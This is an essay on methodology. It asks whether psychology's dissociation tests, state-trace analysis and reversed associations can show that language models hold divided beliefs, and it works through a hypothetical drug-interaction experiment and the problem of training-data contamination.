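# Applying human dissociation tests to language models: validity problems and standards of evidence

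## Human dissociation tests and the claim about language models

In psychology, a dissociation is a difference between two measures, or in how some factor affects them, that researchers take as a sign that the two depend on different states or processes. In the classic example, people with severe amnesia may remember nothing of a word list they read a few minutes ago, yet fill in missing letters more easily in those words than in words that were not on the list. Psychologists concluded that deliberate recall is at least partly separate from whatever helps people fill in the letters.

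In some dissociations, a person sincerely says one thing while their sweating, gaze or later choices fit the opposite belief. One explanation is compartmentalized belief (philosophers often say fragmented belief), a belief state whose parts guide different behaviour and may contradict each other. Researchers now report similar mismatches in language models. For example, a model states a fact when asked, then writes advice that ignores it. Whether this supports the same conclusion about models depends on what made the conclusion reasonable in people, and the human evidence is weaker than one might expect.

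### Why some philosophers think human belief is divided

Philosophers commonly model a person's beliefs as one body of information, such as a set of propositions or a credence function, which assigns each proposition a probability. Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, calls these models unified because a single set or function has to explain everything the person does out of belief. Ordinary people do not seem to fit them. In one of Egan's examples, Lucille cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether the child's name was Gretl, she says yes, of course. Both questions need the same piece of information, yet a high credence in "Gretl" would explain only her second answer, and a low credence only her first.

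Egan also tells of a friend whose television went dark when the house lost power in a thunderstorm. The friend went upstairs to check email on the computer instead. The friend knew that computers need electricity but did not use that knowledge, and a unified model cannot represent the difference between lacking information and failing to use it.

The philosopher David Lewis described a contradiction in his own beliefs. He once believed that the railway in Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. In Egan's version of the story, which adds some imagined behaviour, Lewis acts on one consistent picture of the town on the street and another on the train. Egan argues against attributing a single, contradictory model to Lewis, because Lewis does not act like a man who thinks the town is geometrically impossible. He therefore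 compares belief to an atlas, an image from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, in which people use different maps in different situations.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, make the stronger claim that the mind stores beliefs in separate data structures, or fragments, and can access one without the others. On their view, the mind automatically resolves contradictions within a fragment, but beliefs in different fragments can continue to contradict each other. A change of context that is irrelevant to a question should then be able to change a person's answer, because it changes which fragment the mind accesses.

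Bendaña and Mandelbaum's most vivid evidence is a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert. Participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire, one at a time. According to the fifth, the room where the fire started contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. The next message retracted this. Ten minutes later, 90% of those who had seen the correction still referred to the paint or the gas when answering questions about the fire. One participant, asked why the fire had spread so quickly, wrote that oil fires are hard to put out. Over 90% of the group who got the correction immediately could recall it, so they had not missed it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that participants believed both the misinformation and the correction, and that the type of question determined which belief they used.

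That conclusion depends on Bendaña and Mandelbaum's explicit assumption that if a person relies on some information in a real inference, the person believes it. Someone who rejects this assumption can give a more mundane account, in which the participants knew the paint was not there but gave the only explanation of the fire they had read because they had no other.

Egan also worries that a theorist who can posit a new fragment for every situation can fit any behaviour, in which case the explanation only redescribes what the person did. A mismatch between two answers is therefore a poor argument for fragments by itself. The theory also has to predict something, such as which answer the person will give in a new situation.

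### Speech against skin conductance

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring two response channels, or ways a person's state can show itself. The best-known attempt is Gur and Sackeim's *Self-deception* (1979), which sets four conditions for self-deception: a person holds two contradictory beliefs, holds them at the same time, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware. To find such people, Gur and Sackeim played recordings of voices and asked listeners to identify each speaker. Many people dislike or fail to recognize their own recorded voice, which makes voice recognition a convenient task for studying such errors.

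These voice studies also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. People sweat slightly when something significant to them appears. Some listeners said that a voice was not theirs while their skin responded as it does when people recognize themselves. In the first experiment, with 60 undergraduates, Gur and Sackeim interpreted such errors as contradictory beliefs and found correlations suggesting that the errors were motivated. In the second, they gave another 60 participants an experience of success or failure before the test. Those who had failed misidentified their own voice more often, and those who had succeeded misidentified other people's voices more often.

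The skin response provides evidence here that speech cannot, because listeners choose what they say but have little control over sweating. In the experiment reported in *The roles of deception, intention to deceive, and motivation to avoid detection*, skin conductance identified the items that mattered to subjects better than chance, even when they gave no spoken answer.

In 1983 Douglas and Gibbins ran a similar test using the voices of acquaintances and got similar results, which considerably weakened the case for self-deception. Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, argued that if almost the same mismatch appears with someone else's voice, the mismatch does not require self-deception. Presumably few people have a deep motive to hide from themselves that they are hearing a friend. Sackeim and Gur had replied that their case also rested on the experiments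 that varied motive. Gibbins and Douglas offered other explanations of those experiments and left the burden of proof with Sackeim and Gur.

The philosopher Alfred Mele doubted that a skin response to one's own voice shows an underlying belief that the voice is one's own. In *Real self-deception* (1997), he suggests that the body's threshold for reacting to the voice may be lower than the threshold for believing, even unconsciously, that it is one's own. And if the skin response does indicate a belief, the belief might only be that the voice is familiar, which is compatible with believing that it is not one's own.

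Sackeim and Gur replied, in a commentary published with Mele's article, that if only self-report counts as evidence of belief, nobody could ever detect a belief that its owner is unaware of, and decades of research on lie detection would make no sense. This seems right as a reply to someone who refuses to consider bodily measures at all. It is less effective against the objection about thresholds, which is that we need evidence that this particular response accompanies belief and not something weaker.

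The commentator Gibbins thought that partial belief removes the puzzle. If we apply his idea to the recordings, a listener who is 40% confident that a voice is her own will say "no" and may well sweat a little. She has only one belief, and she holds it hesitantly. PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception* describes an experiment in which skin conductance was low when participants told the truth, high when they deceived, and in between when they were uncertain how well they had performed. The researchers took the middle value as a sign of self-deception, but uncertainty alone would also produce it.

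Mele ended his article by challenging readers to produce convincing evidence that anyone believes something and its opposite at once. Levy proposed in 2009 that anosognosia meets this challenge, because patients with the condition seem to believe that nothing is wrong with them while some of their behaviour suggests that they are aware of their illness. Philosophers have continued to dispute this, for instance in *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?*, so after several decades the strongest reading of this kind of dissociation still lacks an example that everyone accepts.

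### Looking against answering

Developmental psychologists found another kind of mismatch in false-belief tasks, which test whether a child understands that someone else can be wrong. In Clements and Perner's 1994 version, a toy mouse puts his cheese in one box and leaves to sleep. Another character then moves the cheese to a second box. The mouse can return through either of two holes, one beside each box. Before the mouse reappears, the experimenter wonders aloud where he will look and records where the child looks. The experimenter then asks the child directly, and the child can answer in words or by pointing.

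Most children from just under three years looked towards the empty box, where the mouse would expect to find his cheese. Far fewer chose that box when asked. Clements and Perner took this as a sign that children understand belief implicitly before they understand it explicitly.

The experimenter records the child's gaze before asking the question, so the child does not have to understand the question, compose an answer, or resist pointing at the cheese. This also weakens the comparison, because the spoken test is harder for reasons unrelated to beliefs about mice. A child with one modest understanding of the situation could pass the gaze test and fail the spoken one.

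Kulke, von Duhn, Schneider and Rakoczy (2018) tried to replicate four influential tasks, similar to the mouse story but developed later, that infer an understanding of false belief from where people look in advance. They used the original materials and preregistered their plans. Only one task replicated reliably, and it stopped replicating once they removed flaws in its design. Performance on one task also did not correlate with performance on the others, which is odd if all four measure the same ability. These results do not directly refute Clements and Perner, but a dissociation needs two sound measures, and the looking measure may be unsound.

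### Memory across identities

The last paradigm comes from psychiatry. In dissociative identity disorder, once known as multiple personality disorder, a person seems to alternate between identities, and one identity often reports no memory of what happened to another. "Dissociative" is a clinical term here and doesn't refer to a dissociation between two measures. If those reports are accurate, the disorder is a very clear case of a compartmentalized mind.

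Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012) checked the reports with reaction times. They tested eleven patients while each was in an identity that claimed amnesia. The patient pressed one button for a few target words and another for all other words, some of which were autobiographical details that only a different identity was supposed to know. People tend to be slower to reject a word that means something to them, and the patients' responses showed that they recognized the details. Huntjens and colleagues concluded that the information had passed between identities, and that the definition of the disorder should treat the amnesia as something patients experience and report.

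A patient's own account can only repeat the claim of amnesia. Reaction times can test it, because delays of a fraction of a second are much harder to control on purpose. A slow button press shows recognition at some level, but a patient could recognize a word without being able to recall the event behind it. Different nonverbal measures can also give conflicting results. In *Behavioral and Physiological Measures in the Detection of Concealed Information*, Gronau, Ben-Shakhar and Cohen (2005) had participants name the colours in which words appeared. Skin conductance distinguished both personally significant words, such as the participant's own name, and words related to a mock crime from neutral words. Reaction time distinguished only the personally significant words. Autobiographical details are therefore a sensible choice for a reaction-time test, and a null result with other material would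 prove little.

In this study, speech and a second measure disagreed, much as they did in the study with recorded voices, but the finding counts against a divided memory. Such a mismatch can mean that a person has two states, or equally that the person has one state and reports it mistakenly.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function with fixed numerical settings, its parameters, which training on a huge body of text has adjusted. A user types a prompt. The program joins it to any standing instructions and to the conversation so far, and the whole of this text is the context. From the context the model computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole answer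 is the product of the steps:

p(answer | prompt) = p(word 1 | prompt) × p(word 2 | prompt, word 1) × p(word 3 | prompt, words 1 and 2) × …

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 after some question. Someone who asks the question in ten fresh conversations will get about eight yeses and two noes, though the model has not changed. A setting called temperature raises or lowers the probability of the likely words relative to the others, and at its lowest value the program always picks the most probable word.

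Many current models also write out some reasoning before they answer. They produce this reasoning word by word, by the same procedure as the answer, and it becomes part of the context for the answer. A model that has just written "check for interactions with the patient's other medicines" has different context for its answer from a model that has not. An experimenter who allows reasoning in one task and forbids it in another may therefore create a mismatch through that difference alone.

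Two features of this process matter for dissociation tests. First, the parameters are ordinarily the same in every conversation, and nothing passes from one conversation to the next unless someone puts it in the context. An experimenter can therefore ask a model the same question a thousand times without it remembering the earlier attempts, which no one can do with Lucille or a three-year-old. Second, context changes a model's behaviour all the time, by design. Bendaña and Mandelbaum treat sensitivity to irrelevant context as evidence of fragments in people, but some sensitivity of that kind is expected in a language model, so Egan's worry about explanations that only redescribe the behaviour applies even more strongly.

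### The drug-pair example

An experimenter could test a model on 100 pairs of drugs using two tasks. In task A, the experimenter asks directly whether each pair is dangerous together. In task B, which uses separate conversations, the model drafts care plans for invented patients, and each plan gives it an opportunity to combine one of the pairs. For example, nitroglycerin, which people take for angina, and sildenafil, the drug in Viagra, can together cause a severe drop in blood pressure. In task A, the experimenter asks whether it is safe to take both. In task B, the patient has angina, already carries nitroglycerin, and wants treatment for erectile dysfunction.

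Suppose the model calls this pair dangerous in task A but prescribes sildenafil without warning in task B, and that the same happens with 15 other pairs. A researcher might claim that the model has compartmentalized belief. On this view, the part of its belief state that guides its answers to questions contains the information that the pair is dangerous, while the part that guides its plans either lacks that information or contradicts it. Lacking the information is different from contradicting it. A model that overlooks the danger when planning is like the friend in the power cut, who never believed that the computer would run without electricity. Showing that the model also "believes" the pair is safe would require further evidence, perhaps a plan that gives the combination's safety as a reason for choosing it.

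If the claim is true, a hospital that vets the model with direct questions learns little about the plans it will write. The same would be true if the mismatch between its answers and its plans had a more ordinary cause, but the remedy would probably be different.

One of three threats to the inference from these 16 pairs is that the items may resemble text in the model's training data. Warnings about nitroglycerin and sildenafil appear in many leaflets and web pages, so the training data very likely includes them. The model may therefore get task A right by doing little more than completing a common sentence, whereas no leaflet contains this patient's care plan. The problem is worse for psychological tests, since stories like the one about the mouse and the cheese have been in print for decades.

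Another difficulty is that language models lack a separate channel. The skin response was informative because it did not pass through the listener's choice of words. A language model has no skin or gaze, and it produces its text for both task A and task B by the same word-by-word procedure. The tasks differ in length, format and difficulty, much as looking and answering differed for the children, but a care plan does not provide a second route to the model's state the way sweating does for a person. Researchers have to look for a substitute in other kinds of text or inside the model. They can also look for a more informative pattern than a single mismatch, such as a double dissociation, in which task A is impaired and task B is spared in one case, and the reverse is true in another.

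The last is noise. Bendaña and Mandelbaum discuss an experiment in which people guessed twice at quantities such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess, and they infer that the guesses came from different fragments. But two random draws from a single spread of possible guesses would also have errors that partly cancel, and a language model makes a random draw at every word. Suppose a model recognizes the danger of any given pair with probability 0.8, in both questions and plans, and the experimenter runs each task once. The chance that it gets a pair right in task A and wrong in task B is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Over 100 pairs, a model with no division in it would therefore produce about 16 apparent contradictions.

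## Deciding what pattern of results would show two states

An experimenter can reduce the effect of random sampling by running each drug pair through both tasks many times. Suppose that after fifty runs of each pair on each task, the model still flags far more dangerous pairs when asked directly than when writing care plans. The gap is probably real, but planning might be harder, so the gap alone doesn't show that two states produced it. Psychologists have argued for decades about which patterns of results would show more than a difference in difficulty.

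### Single and double dissociations

In a single dissociation, something (in neuropsychology, usually brain damage) impairs one task and spares another. The philosopher Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, repeats the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so nobody would conclude from this that the brain has a separate system for them. Shallice calls such a result a resource artefact. Damage leaves a system with less of the resources it needs, and the harder task suffers first.

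The drug test has the same weakness. A model that drafts a care plan has to detect the dangerous pair while choosing treatments and tracking the patient's history. We would expect it to do worse on plans even if it used the same information about the drugs in both tasks.

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a double dissociation, in which a second case shows the reverse pattern. The standard example is two memory patients, HM and KF. After surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of his brain, HM could no longer form long-term memories of new events, but he could still repeat six digits in order. KF had a severe head injury and, after hearing two digits, could recall only the first, but his long-term learning was normal. If HM had failed at long-term learning only because it was the harder task, KF should have failed at it too.

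Shallice found that a double dissociation can still be a resource artefact if researchers define it loosely. Suppose that one system performs both tasks. Mild damage leaves one patient with 95% on reading and 75% on naming, and severe damage leaves another with 20% on reading and 40% on naming. The first patient is better at reading and the second at naming, although they differ only in how much damage they have. But the severely damaged patient is worse at both tasks. Researchers can exclude this explanation by requiring a crossover like that of HM and KF, in which each patient clearly outperforms the other on one task.

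A double dissociation in the drug test would need two different changes to the model or its prompts. One would lower its score on direct questions without affecting its plans, and the other would do the reverse.

### How one quantity can produce a gap

Some arithmetic shows how little a single dissociation proves. Let s be the strength with which the model represents the danger of a pair, and suppose that s is the only thing that varies between pairs. The model's probability of recognizing the danger in each task is:

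A = logistic(s + 2)

B = logistic(s − 1)

Here logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The +2 and −1 make task B harder than task A. If s is 3 for well-known pairs, the model recognizes 99% of the dangers in direct questions and 88% in plans. If s is 1 for obscure pairs, it recognizes 95% and 50%. The same s determines performance on both tasks, but an experimenter who saw only the scores might report that obscurity barely affects the model's answers but greatly impairs its plans, and propose that separate stores of drug knowledge guide the two.

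Researchers usually analyse such results by asking whether the drop in one task (38 percentage points) is reliably larger than the drop in the other (4 points). Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, point out that inferring two processes from this comparison requires assuming that scores rise linearly with the underlying quantity. Percentages can't keep doing so, because they stop at 100. In the example, task A is so close to the ceiling that a large loss of s barely lowers its score. If we convert the probabilities to log-odds, which makes the logistic function a straight line, both tasks drop by exactly 2.

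Now add a third group of pairs, which seldom appear in lists of warnings but often appear in published case reports about patients. Suppose the results are these:

| Drug pairs | Task A (questions) | Task B (plans) | Value of s that would explain both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 0.99 | 0.88 | 3 |
| Obscure | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1 |
| From case reports | 0.90 | 0.70 | none |

For the case-report pairs, a score of 0.90 on questions requires an s of about 0.2, while 0.70 on plans requires about 1.85. Changing the formulas would not remove this mismatch, as long as both scores still rise with s. The case-report pairs score lower than the obscure pairs on questions, which requires a lower s, but higher on plans, which requires a higher s. If we plot plans against questions, a curve through these two points has to fall, so no single rising curve can pass through all three points.

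### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can mimic double as well as single dissociations. They proposed a stricter pattern called a reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, define it as a pattern in which the two scores change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. The drug results meet this definition because both scores fall from the well-known pairs to the obscure ones, while from the obscure pairs to the case-report pairs one score falls and the other rises.

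Both findings are required because one quantity might help one task and harm the other. Suppose a plan counts as successful only if it treats the patient's complaint, and the model varies only in how cautious it is. A more cautious model flags more dangers in answer to questions and treats fewer patients. Its two scores always move in opposite directions, which looks like a crossover but needs only one quantity. A reversed association, which requires both findings, excludes this explanation as well. Kadlec and van Rooij note that if all the relationships are increasing, the opposite movement is enough by itself. That assumption is reasonable for the strength of drug knowledge, which ought to help with both tasks.

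A single dissociation rules out only explanations in which the two scores must respond equally. A double dissociation with a crossover rules out explanations based on any single quantity that helps both tasks. A reversed association rules out explanations based on any single quantity that consistently helps or consistently harms each task.

Dunn and Kirsner also claimed that a reversed association appears only when the underlying processes are independent. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample in which one quantity, p, controls two processes. The processes have strengths p and −p², and performance on a task is their sum, p − p². As p grows, performance improves until p reaches 0.5 and then gets worse. If performance on another task improves steadily with p, the two tasks can show a reversed association even though p alone determines performance on both.

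Something similar could happen with drugs. Familiarity with two drugs might help a model recognize that they are dangerous together, but it might also make the model more likely to prescribe each of them out of habit. If the second effect is stronger for the most familiar drugs, the model's plans get worse while its direct answers keep improving.

### State-trace analysis

Real results contain measurement error, so a researcher needs a way to decide whether points depart from a single curve by more than chance would produce. State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, does this by plotting one measure against the other across many conditions. Stephens and colleagues explain the method with a 2005 experiment by Evans and Curtis-Holmes on dual-process theories, which hold that people reason with a fast, intuitive process and a slow, deliberate one.

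Evans and Curtis-Holmes asked participants to judge whether arguments were logically valid. The arguments were either valid or invalid, and their conclusions were either believable or unbelievable, such as "some astronauts are not healthy people". Under time pressure, people relied more on whether the conclusion was believable and less on whether the argument was valid. Evans and Curtis-Holmes took this as a sign that time pressure had suppressed the deliberate process.

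To draw the plot, the researcher picks the factor that, according to the theory, changes the balance between the two processes. Here that factor is time pressure, so one axis shows how often people accepted an argument under pressure and the other shows how often they accepted it without pressure. Each of the four combinations of validity and believability gives one point. If a single latent variable (an unobserved quantity, here perhaps how strong an argument feels) drives both measures, and both rise with it, then the points lie on one rising curve, which means the four kinds of argument have the same order on both axes, from least to most accepted.

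A statistical test then allows for error. A program finds the points closest to the data that keep the same order on both axes, and measures how far the data are from them. It then simulates many experiments in which the true points lie on a single curve. If few of these simulations produce a misfit as large as the real one, the researcher rejects the single curve. The points from the 2005 experiment lay very close to a rising curve, and the test did not reject it.

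In the drug test, the axes would be scores on tasks A and B, and each point would be a group of pairs or a style of prompt. If the groups range from pairs that every textbook mentions to pairs that hardly anyone has heard of, both scores will fall steeply and the plot will look like one rising curve almost regardless of what produced it. To be able to detect two states, the experimenter needs some groups that score about the same on one task and might differ on the other.

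Stephens and colleagues applied the test 16 times to data from nine papers that Evans and Stanovich had cited in 2013 as important experimental evidence for dual-process theories of reasoning. Most of the papers did not report standard deviations, which measure how widely participants' scores spread. Stephens and colleagues therefore tried three plausible values, using as a guide studies with average standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.25. Six of the 16 tests rejected a single curve at an optimistic 0.10, but none did at 0.20 or 0.30. They also reanalysed 28 papers on how people learn categories, another field with a well-known two-system theory, and report that most of the evidence for two systems disappears there too.

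This is a serious problem for the claim that the experiments demonstrated two processes, but it is weak evidence that there is only one. A test can fail to reject a single curve because the curve is right or because the data are too noisy to show that it is wrong, and assuming a larger standard deviation makes the second explanation more likely. For the most part, Stephens and colleagues conclude only that the data do not rule out one latent variable.

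### What a state-trace plot can count

Bamber thinks researchers have expected too much of his method. In *State trace analysis*, Ashby and Bamber (2022) call it the best available way to find how many quantities vary across a set of tasks, but deny that it can identify how many systems a mind has. Ashby has a stake in this, since he helped develop the two-system theory of category learning that Stephens and colleagues criticized. But the main arguments are mathematical, so readers can check them without trusting either side.

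One complaint concerns the word "disappearing". Ashby and Bamber prove that a rising curve excludes a double dissociation but is compatible with any number of single ones. The well-known and obscure drug pairs are an example, since they lie on one rising curve and the gap between their effects on the two tasks remains. All 28 papers on category learning tested predictions of single dissociations, so a rising curve could not show that those dissociations were absent. The complaint seems correct, but much of the original criticism still holds. Stephens and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the dissociations required two processes, and a single dissociation on a rising curve does not require two.

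A harder problem is what to conclude when the points do not fit one curve. Ashby and Bamber imagine firing a cannon while varying the angle of the barrel, the weight of the gunpowder and the weight of the ball, and recording how high the ball goes, how far it goes and how long it stays in the air. Two numbers, the ball's horizontal and vertical speed as it leaves the barrel, explain all the results. People who agree about every measurement could still disagree about whether the flight involves two processes. One person could say that Newton's laws describe a single process. Another could say that there are two, because the powder and the ball's weight set the speed and the barrel sets the direction. A third could also count two, but divide them into vertical motion, which gravity affects, and horizontal motion, which it doesn't.

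Ashby and Bamber define a single-system model as one in which any change that affects performance on one task also affects performance on the other. They prove that for any plot a single-system model produces, some multiple-system model can produce the same plot. They also prove the reverse, except when part of the plot is exactly horizontal or vertical. An exactly horizontal stretch would mean that some factor changes one score without affecting the other. An experiment can hardly establish this, because a very small effect would look the same.

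Ashby and Bamber also object to the assumption that performance only rises with the underlying quantity. In one of their examples, people sort striped patches into categories. If only the width of the stripes matters, paying more attention to width always helps. If width and angle matter equally, performance is best when attention is divided evenly, and it gets worse as attention shifts from there towards width. A single quantity, the share of attention given to width, then produces a curve that rises and falls, so a researcher who treats every departure from a rising curve as evidence of two quantities would be wrong. Ashby and Bamber prefer to ask whether the points lie on a single curve of any shape, although this takes many more conditions to establish.

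For the drug test, the three groups of pairs in the table would show that something other than s varies, provided that s helps with both tasks. The other quantity could be the strength of a separate belief about the drugs, the model's habit of including warnings when it writes about a certain kind of patient, or its ability to keep track of a long medical history. Adding a third task, such as checking a plan that someone else wrote, would let the experimenter distinguish two varying quantities from three or more, but it wouldn't show that any of them was a belief.

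### Double dissociations in systems with shared parts

The same difficulty affects double dissociations, even those with a proper crossover. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines two tasks that share all their machinery except for one tiny component that only task A needs and another that only task B needs. Damage to either component produces a dissociation as extreme as you like, and the two together make a double dissociation. Yet it would be strange to say that different systems perform the tasks.

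Chater uses allergies to illustrate how a double dissociation can arise within a single system. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts. Someone who knew nothing about anatomy might wrongly infer that each food has its own digestive system. The components of the system need not be exclusive to one task either. An athlete with blisters from the javelin may still be able to put the shot, and one with blisters from the shot may still be able to throw the javelin, because the two sports put pressure on different parts of the same hand.

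In his last example, the two tasks differ only in how people can do them after an injury. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally involve standing up and using the right hand. Someone who injures that hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write well with it. Someone who injures their legs can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. A language model might similarly show a double dissociation if it can answer a question by another route when one is blocked, but has no substitute for some part of planning.

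In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis (1991) systematically damaged a simple electrical system and concluded that double dissociations typically would not reveal the real modules of such a system.

Artificial neural networks allow a more direct test, because the researcher knows how the system was built and can damage it at will. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) trained small networks to copy eight-digit strings of ones and zeros. The exception was that if the first four digits were all the same, the network had to flip the last three. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the rule and 32 followed the exception. A typical network had a single middle layer of 16 units, which the researchers did not divide into separate parts for the rule and the exception.

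Bullinaria and Chater then produced a double dissociation in one small network by removing units and connections. Without one of the middle units, the network made errors on 0.9% of the rule strings and 50% of the exceptions. Without another, it made errors on 50% of the rule strings and 25% of the exceptions. Cutting single connections produced even cleaner contrasts. After one cut, the network made errors on 0.4% of the rule strings and 50% of the exceptions, and after another, on 41.5% of the rule strings and none of the exceptions.

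They drew cautious conclusions because the dissociations in which the network lost the rule were weaker, and because a few units had so much influence that removing one could do great damage. That may not happen in larger networks that spread their work across more units. Weakening all the connections together generally made the networks lose the exceptions and keep the rule. The number of dissociations depended heavily on the task. The result shows that double dissociations are possible without designed modules, but it gives little idea of how often to expect them in a network as large as a language model. Juola and Plunkett later argued that chance alone can produce some double dissociations.

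Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, did something similar for state-trace plots. They used a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds a copy of its internal activity back in as input at the next step. The networks had to predict the next item in a sequence of two symbols. Some trained on sequences in which the third symbol of every triplet matched the first, and others on sequences in which it differed. The researchers plotted how well networks had learned the "same" rule against how well they had learned the "different" rule, at seven stages of training. Then they changed only the learning rate, which controls how much the network adjusts its connections after each error.

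They expected faster learning to move the points further along the same curve, but the plot showed two curves because a higher learning rate helped with the "same" rule more than with the "different" rule. When they repeated the simulation on a simpler network with only one layer of adjustable connections and no feedback, all the points lay on one line. Their statistical test used straight lines, which is a stricter standard than a single rising curve, but they also judged by eye that the separation was clear.

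Most psychologists would call the recurrent network a single system. Yeates and colleagues suggest that the change in learning rate affected its layers of connections differently, so the plot detected much finer-grained processes than anyone intended. The plot can also miss separate processes. If a change affects several processes equally, they move together and produce a single curve. A language model with two separate stores of drug knowledge could produce a single curve if both stores were weaker for obscure pairs.

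### Davies's reply

Critics often present such examples as refuting the rule that a double dissociation implies separate modules. Davies replies that neuropsychologists never needed that rule, since no science deduces its theories from its data. On his account, a double dissociation supports separate modules when they explain it better than the available alternatives do.

According to the dominant model of memory in the 1960s, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. The model could explain HM, whose damage might affect only the later stage, but it could not easily explain KF, whose short-term memory was badly impaired while his long-term learning was normal. When Shallice first heard about KF, he said that such a patient was theoretically impossible. The finding shifted support towards models with another route into long-term memory because it contradicted a definite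 prediction of the dominant model.

Chater accepts something close to this. He thinks that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if a whole class of models can't reproduce it. His example is patients who can read familiar words but not invented ones, a pattern that is hard to explain with some network models of reading. Bullinaria and Chater likewise write that a double dissociation "has no specially decisive importance" compared with other evidence. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how good the alternatives are in a given case. Researchers who have only rough diagrams of a system can easily overlook an alternative that would produce the same results.

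Davies's approach also requires background assumptions. Neuropsychologists generally assume that damage removes parts of the mind without greatly reorganizing the rest. A researcher can come close to guaranteeing this in a network by switching parts off and not training it further. Bullinaria and Chater found that retraining small networks after damage could create, remove or reverse a dissociation.

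A researcher with the drug results could therefore start by listing the rival explanations and what each predicts. If the model has one body of drug knowledge and plans are just harder, the groups of pairs should have the same order of difficulty in both tasks. If the model knows about the dangers but has no habit of mentioning them in plans, a standing instruction to list interactions should raise its plan scores for most pairs. The two-state explanation has to predict something these don't, such as that pairs from case reports will do better in plans than their scores on direct questions suggest, and that giving the model new facts as case reports will improve its plans more than its answers. The table matches the first of these predictions, but the second would be more informative because a researcher could make it before seeing the results.

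## Choosing test items the model has not already seen

The prediction about case reports assumes that the researcher knows which drug pairs the model has read about, and in what kind of text. Few developers publish their training data, so researchers usually have to guess. If they guess wrong, the test may be contaminated, meaning that the model's training data contains test items, their answers or close variants. Contamination can raise the score on one task but not the other, which looks just like a dissociation.

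Task A is contaminated if the training data includes a web page that asks whether nitroglycerin and sildenafil are safe together and answers no, because that page contains both the task's question and its answer. A textbook passage on how nitroglycerin widens blood vessels is acceptable, since the model has to learn about drugs from some source. With a new pair, no text discusses the two drugs together, but the danger follows from published facts about each. For example, one drug might block a liver enzyme that the body needs to clear the other.

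Suppose an experimenter tests two models on 50 familiar pairs and 50 new ones. The table gives the percentage of dangers that each model recognizes:

| Drug pairs | Model X, task A (questions) | Model X, task B (plans) | Model Y, task A (questions) | Model Y, task B (plans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 98 | 60 | 98 | 96 |
| New | 62 | 58 | 85 | 45 |

Over all 100 pairs, both models do 21 percentage points better on questions than on plans. In Model X, nearly all of the gap comes from the familiar pairs, where the model can recite an answer but not a plan. The gap almost disappears on the new pairs, where it can recite neither, so Model X shows a false dissociation.

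Model Y has read textbook cases as well as warnings, so it can also recite a safe plan for the familiar pairs. A real difference appears only with the new pairs, so an experimenter who used only familiar ones would report a dissociation in Model X and none in Model Y.

Model Y's 40-point gap might still mean only that planning is harder. New pairs are also useless if the model can't work them out, since a score of 5% on both tasks wouldn't show how it uses the knowledge it has.

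Someone who believes in fragments might object that Model X is a good example of one, because it uses information in its answers that it doesn't use in its plans. Rewording the direct question helps to settle this. If the model can no longer answer correctly when the question uses brand names, or asks what a pharmacist should tell the customer, then it has memorized a piece of text, which is weak evidence of a belief about the drugs. If it answers every version correctly and still writes dangerous plans, memorizing a particular sentence doesn't explain the difference between its answers and its plans.

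### How well models know published questionnaires

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 21 models had learned four psychological questionnaires. These cover personality, values, moral foundations and the "dark triad" of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy.

To test memory for the items, the researchers gave each model only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, and asked for the exact wording. They then used software to score how close each answer was in meaning to the real item, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity was 0.31. A short definition of the trait that an item measures has an average similarity of 0.32 to the item, so the average model did no better than someone who knew what the questionnaire was about but had never read it. GPT-5 did clearly better, scoring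 0.56.

In another test, Han and colleagues hid the most informative word of each item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved". Models supplied the exact word 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. It is hard to say how much of this is memory, because measuring how often guessing succeeds would require a model that had certainly never seen the questionnaires, and nobody has one.

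The models' results look much stronger on questions about how the test is scored. They averaged an F1 score of 0.94 when matching each item to the trait it measures, where random guessing among five traits would give 0.2. F1 combines the share of a model's matches that are right with the share of the right matches it finds. Han and colleagues count this as memorization, but any fluent reader could tell that being reserved is related to extraversion. The models also had to state how many points each answer earns, including on items with reversed scoring. Their average error was 0.44 points, and GPT-5's was 0.01. Random answers on a five-point scale would be wrong by 1.60 points on average.

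Finally, the researchers told each model what score to achieve on an item and let it choose the answer. On a five-point scale, the models missed the target by 0.45 points on average and GPT-5 by 0.10, compared with 1.73 for random choices. For test design, it hardly matters whether this ability comes from memory or from understanding the question, because either way the model can work out what an item measures and answer to produce a particular result. The experiment does not show whether models do this without an instruction.

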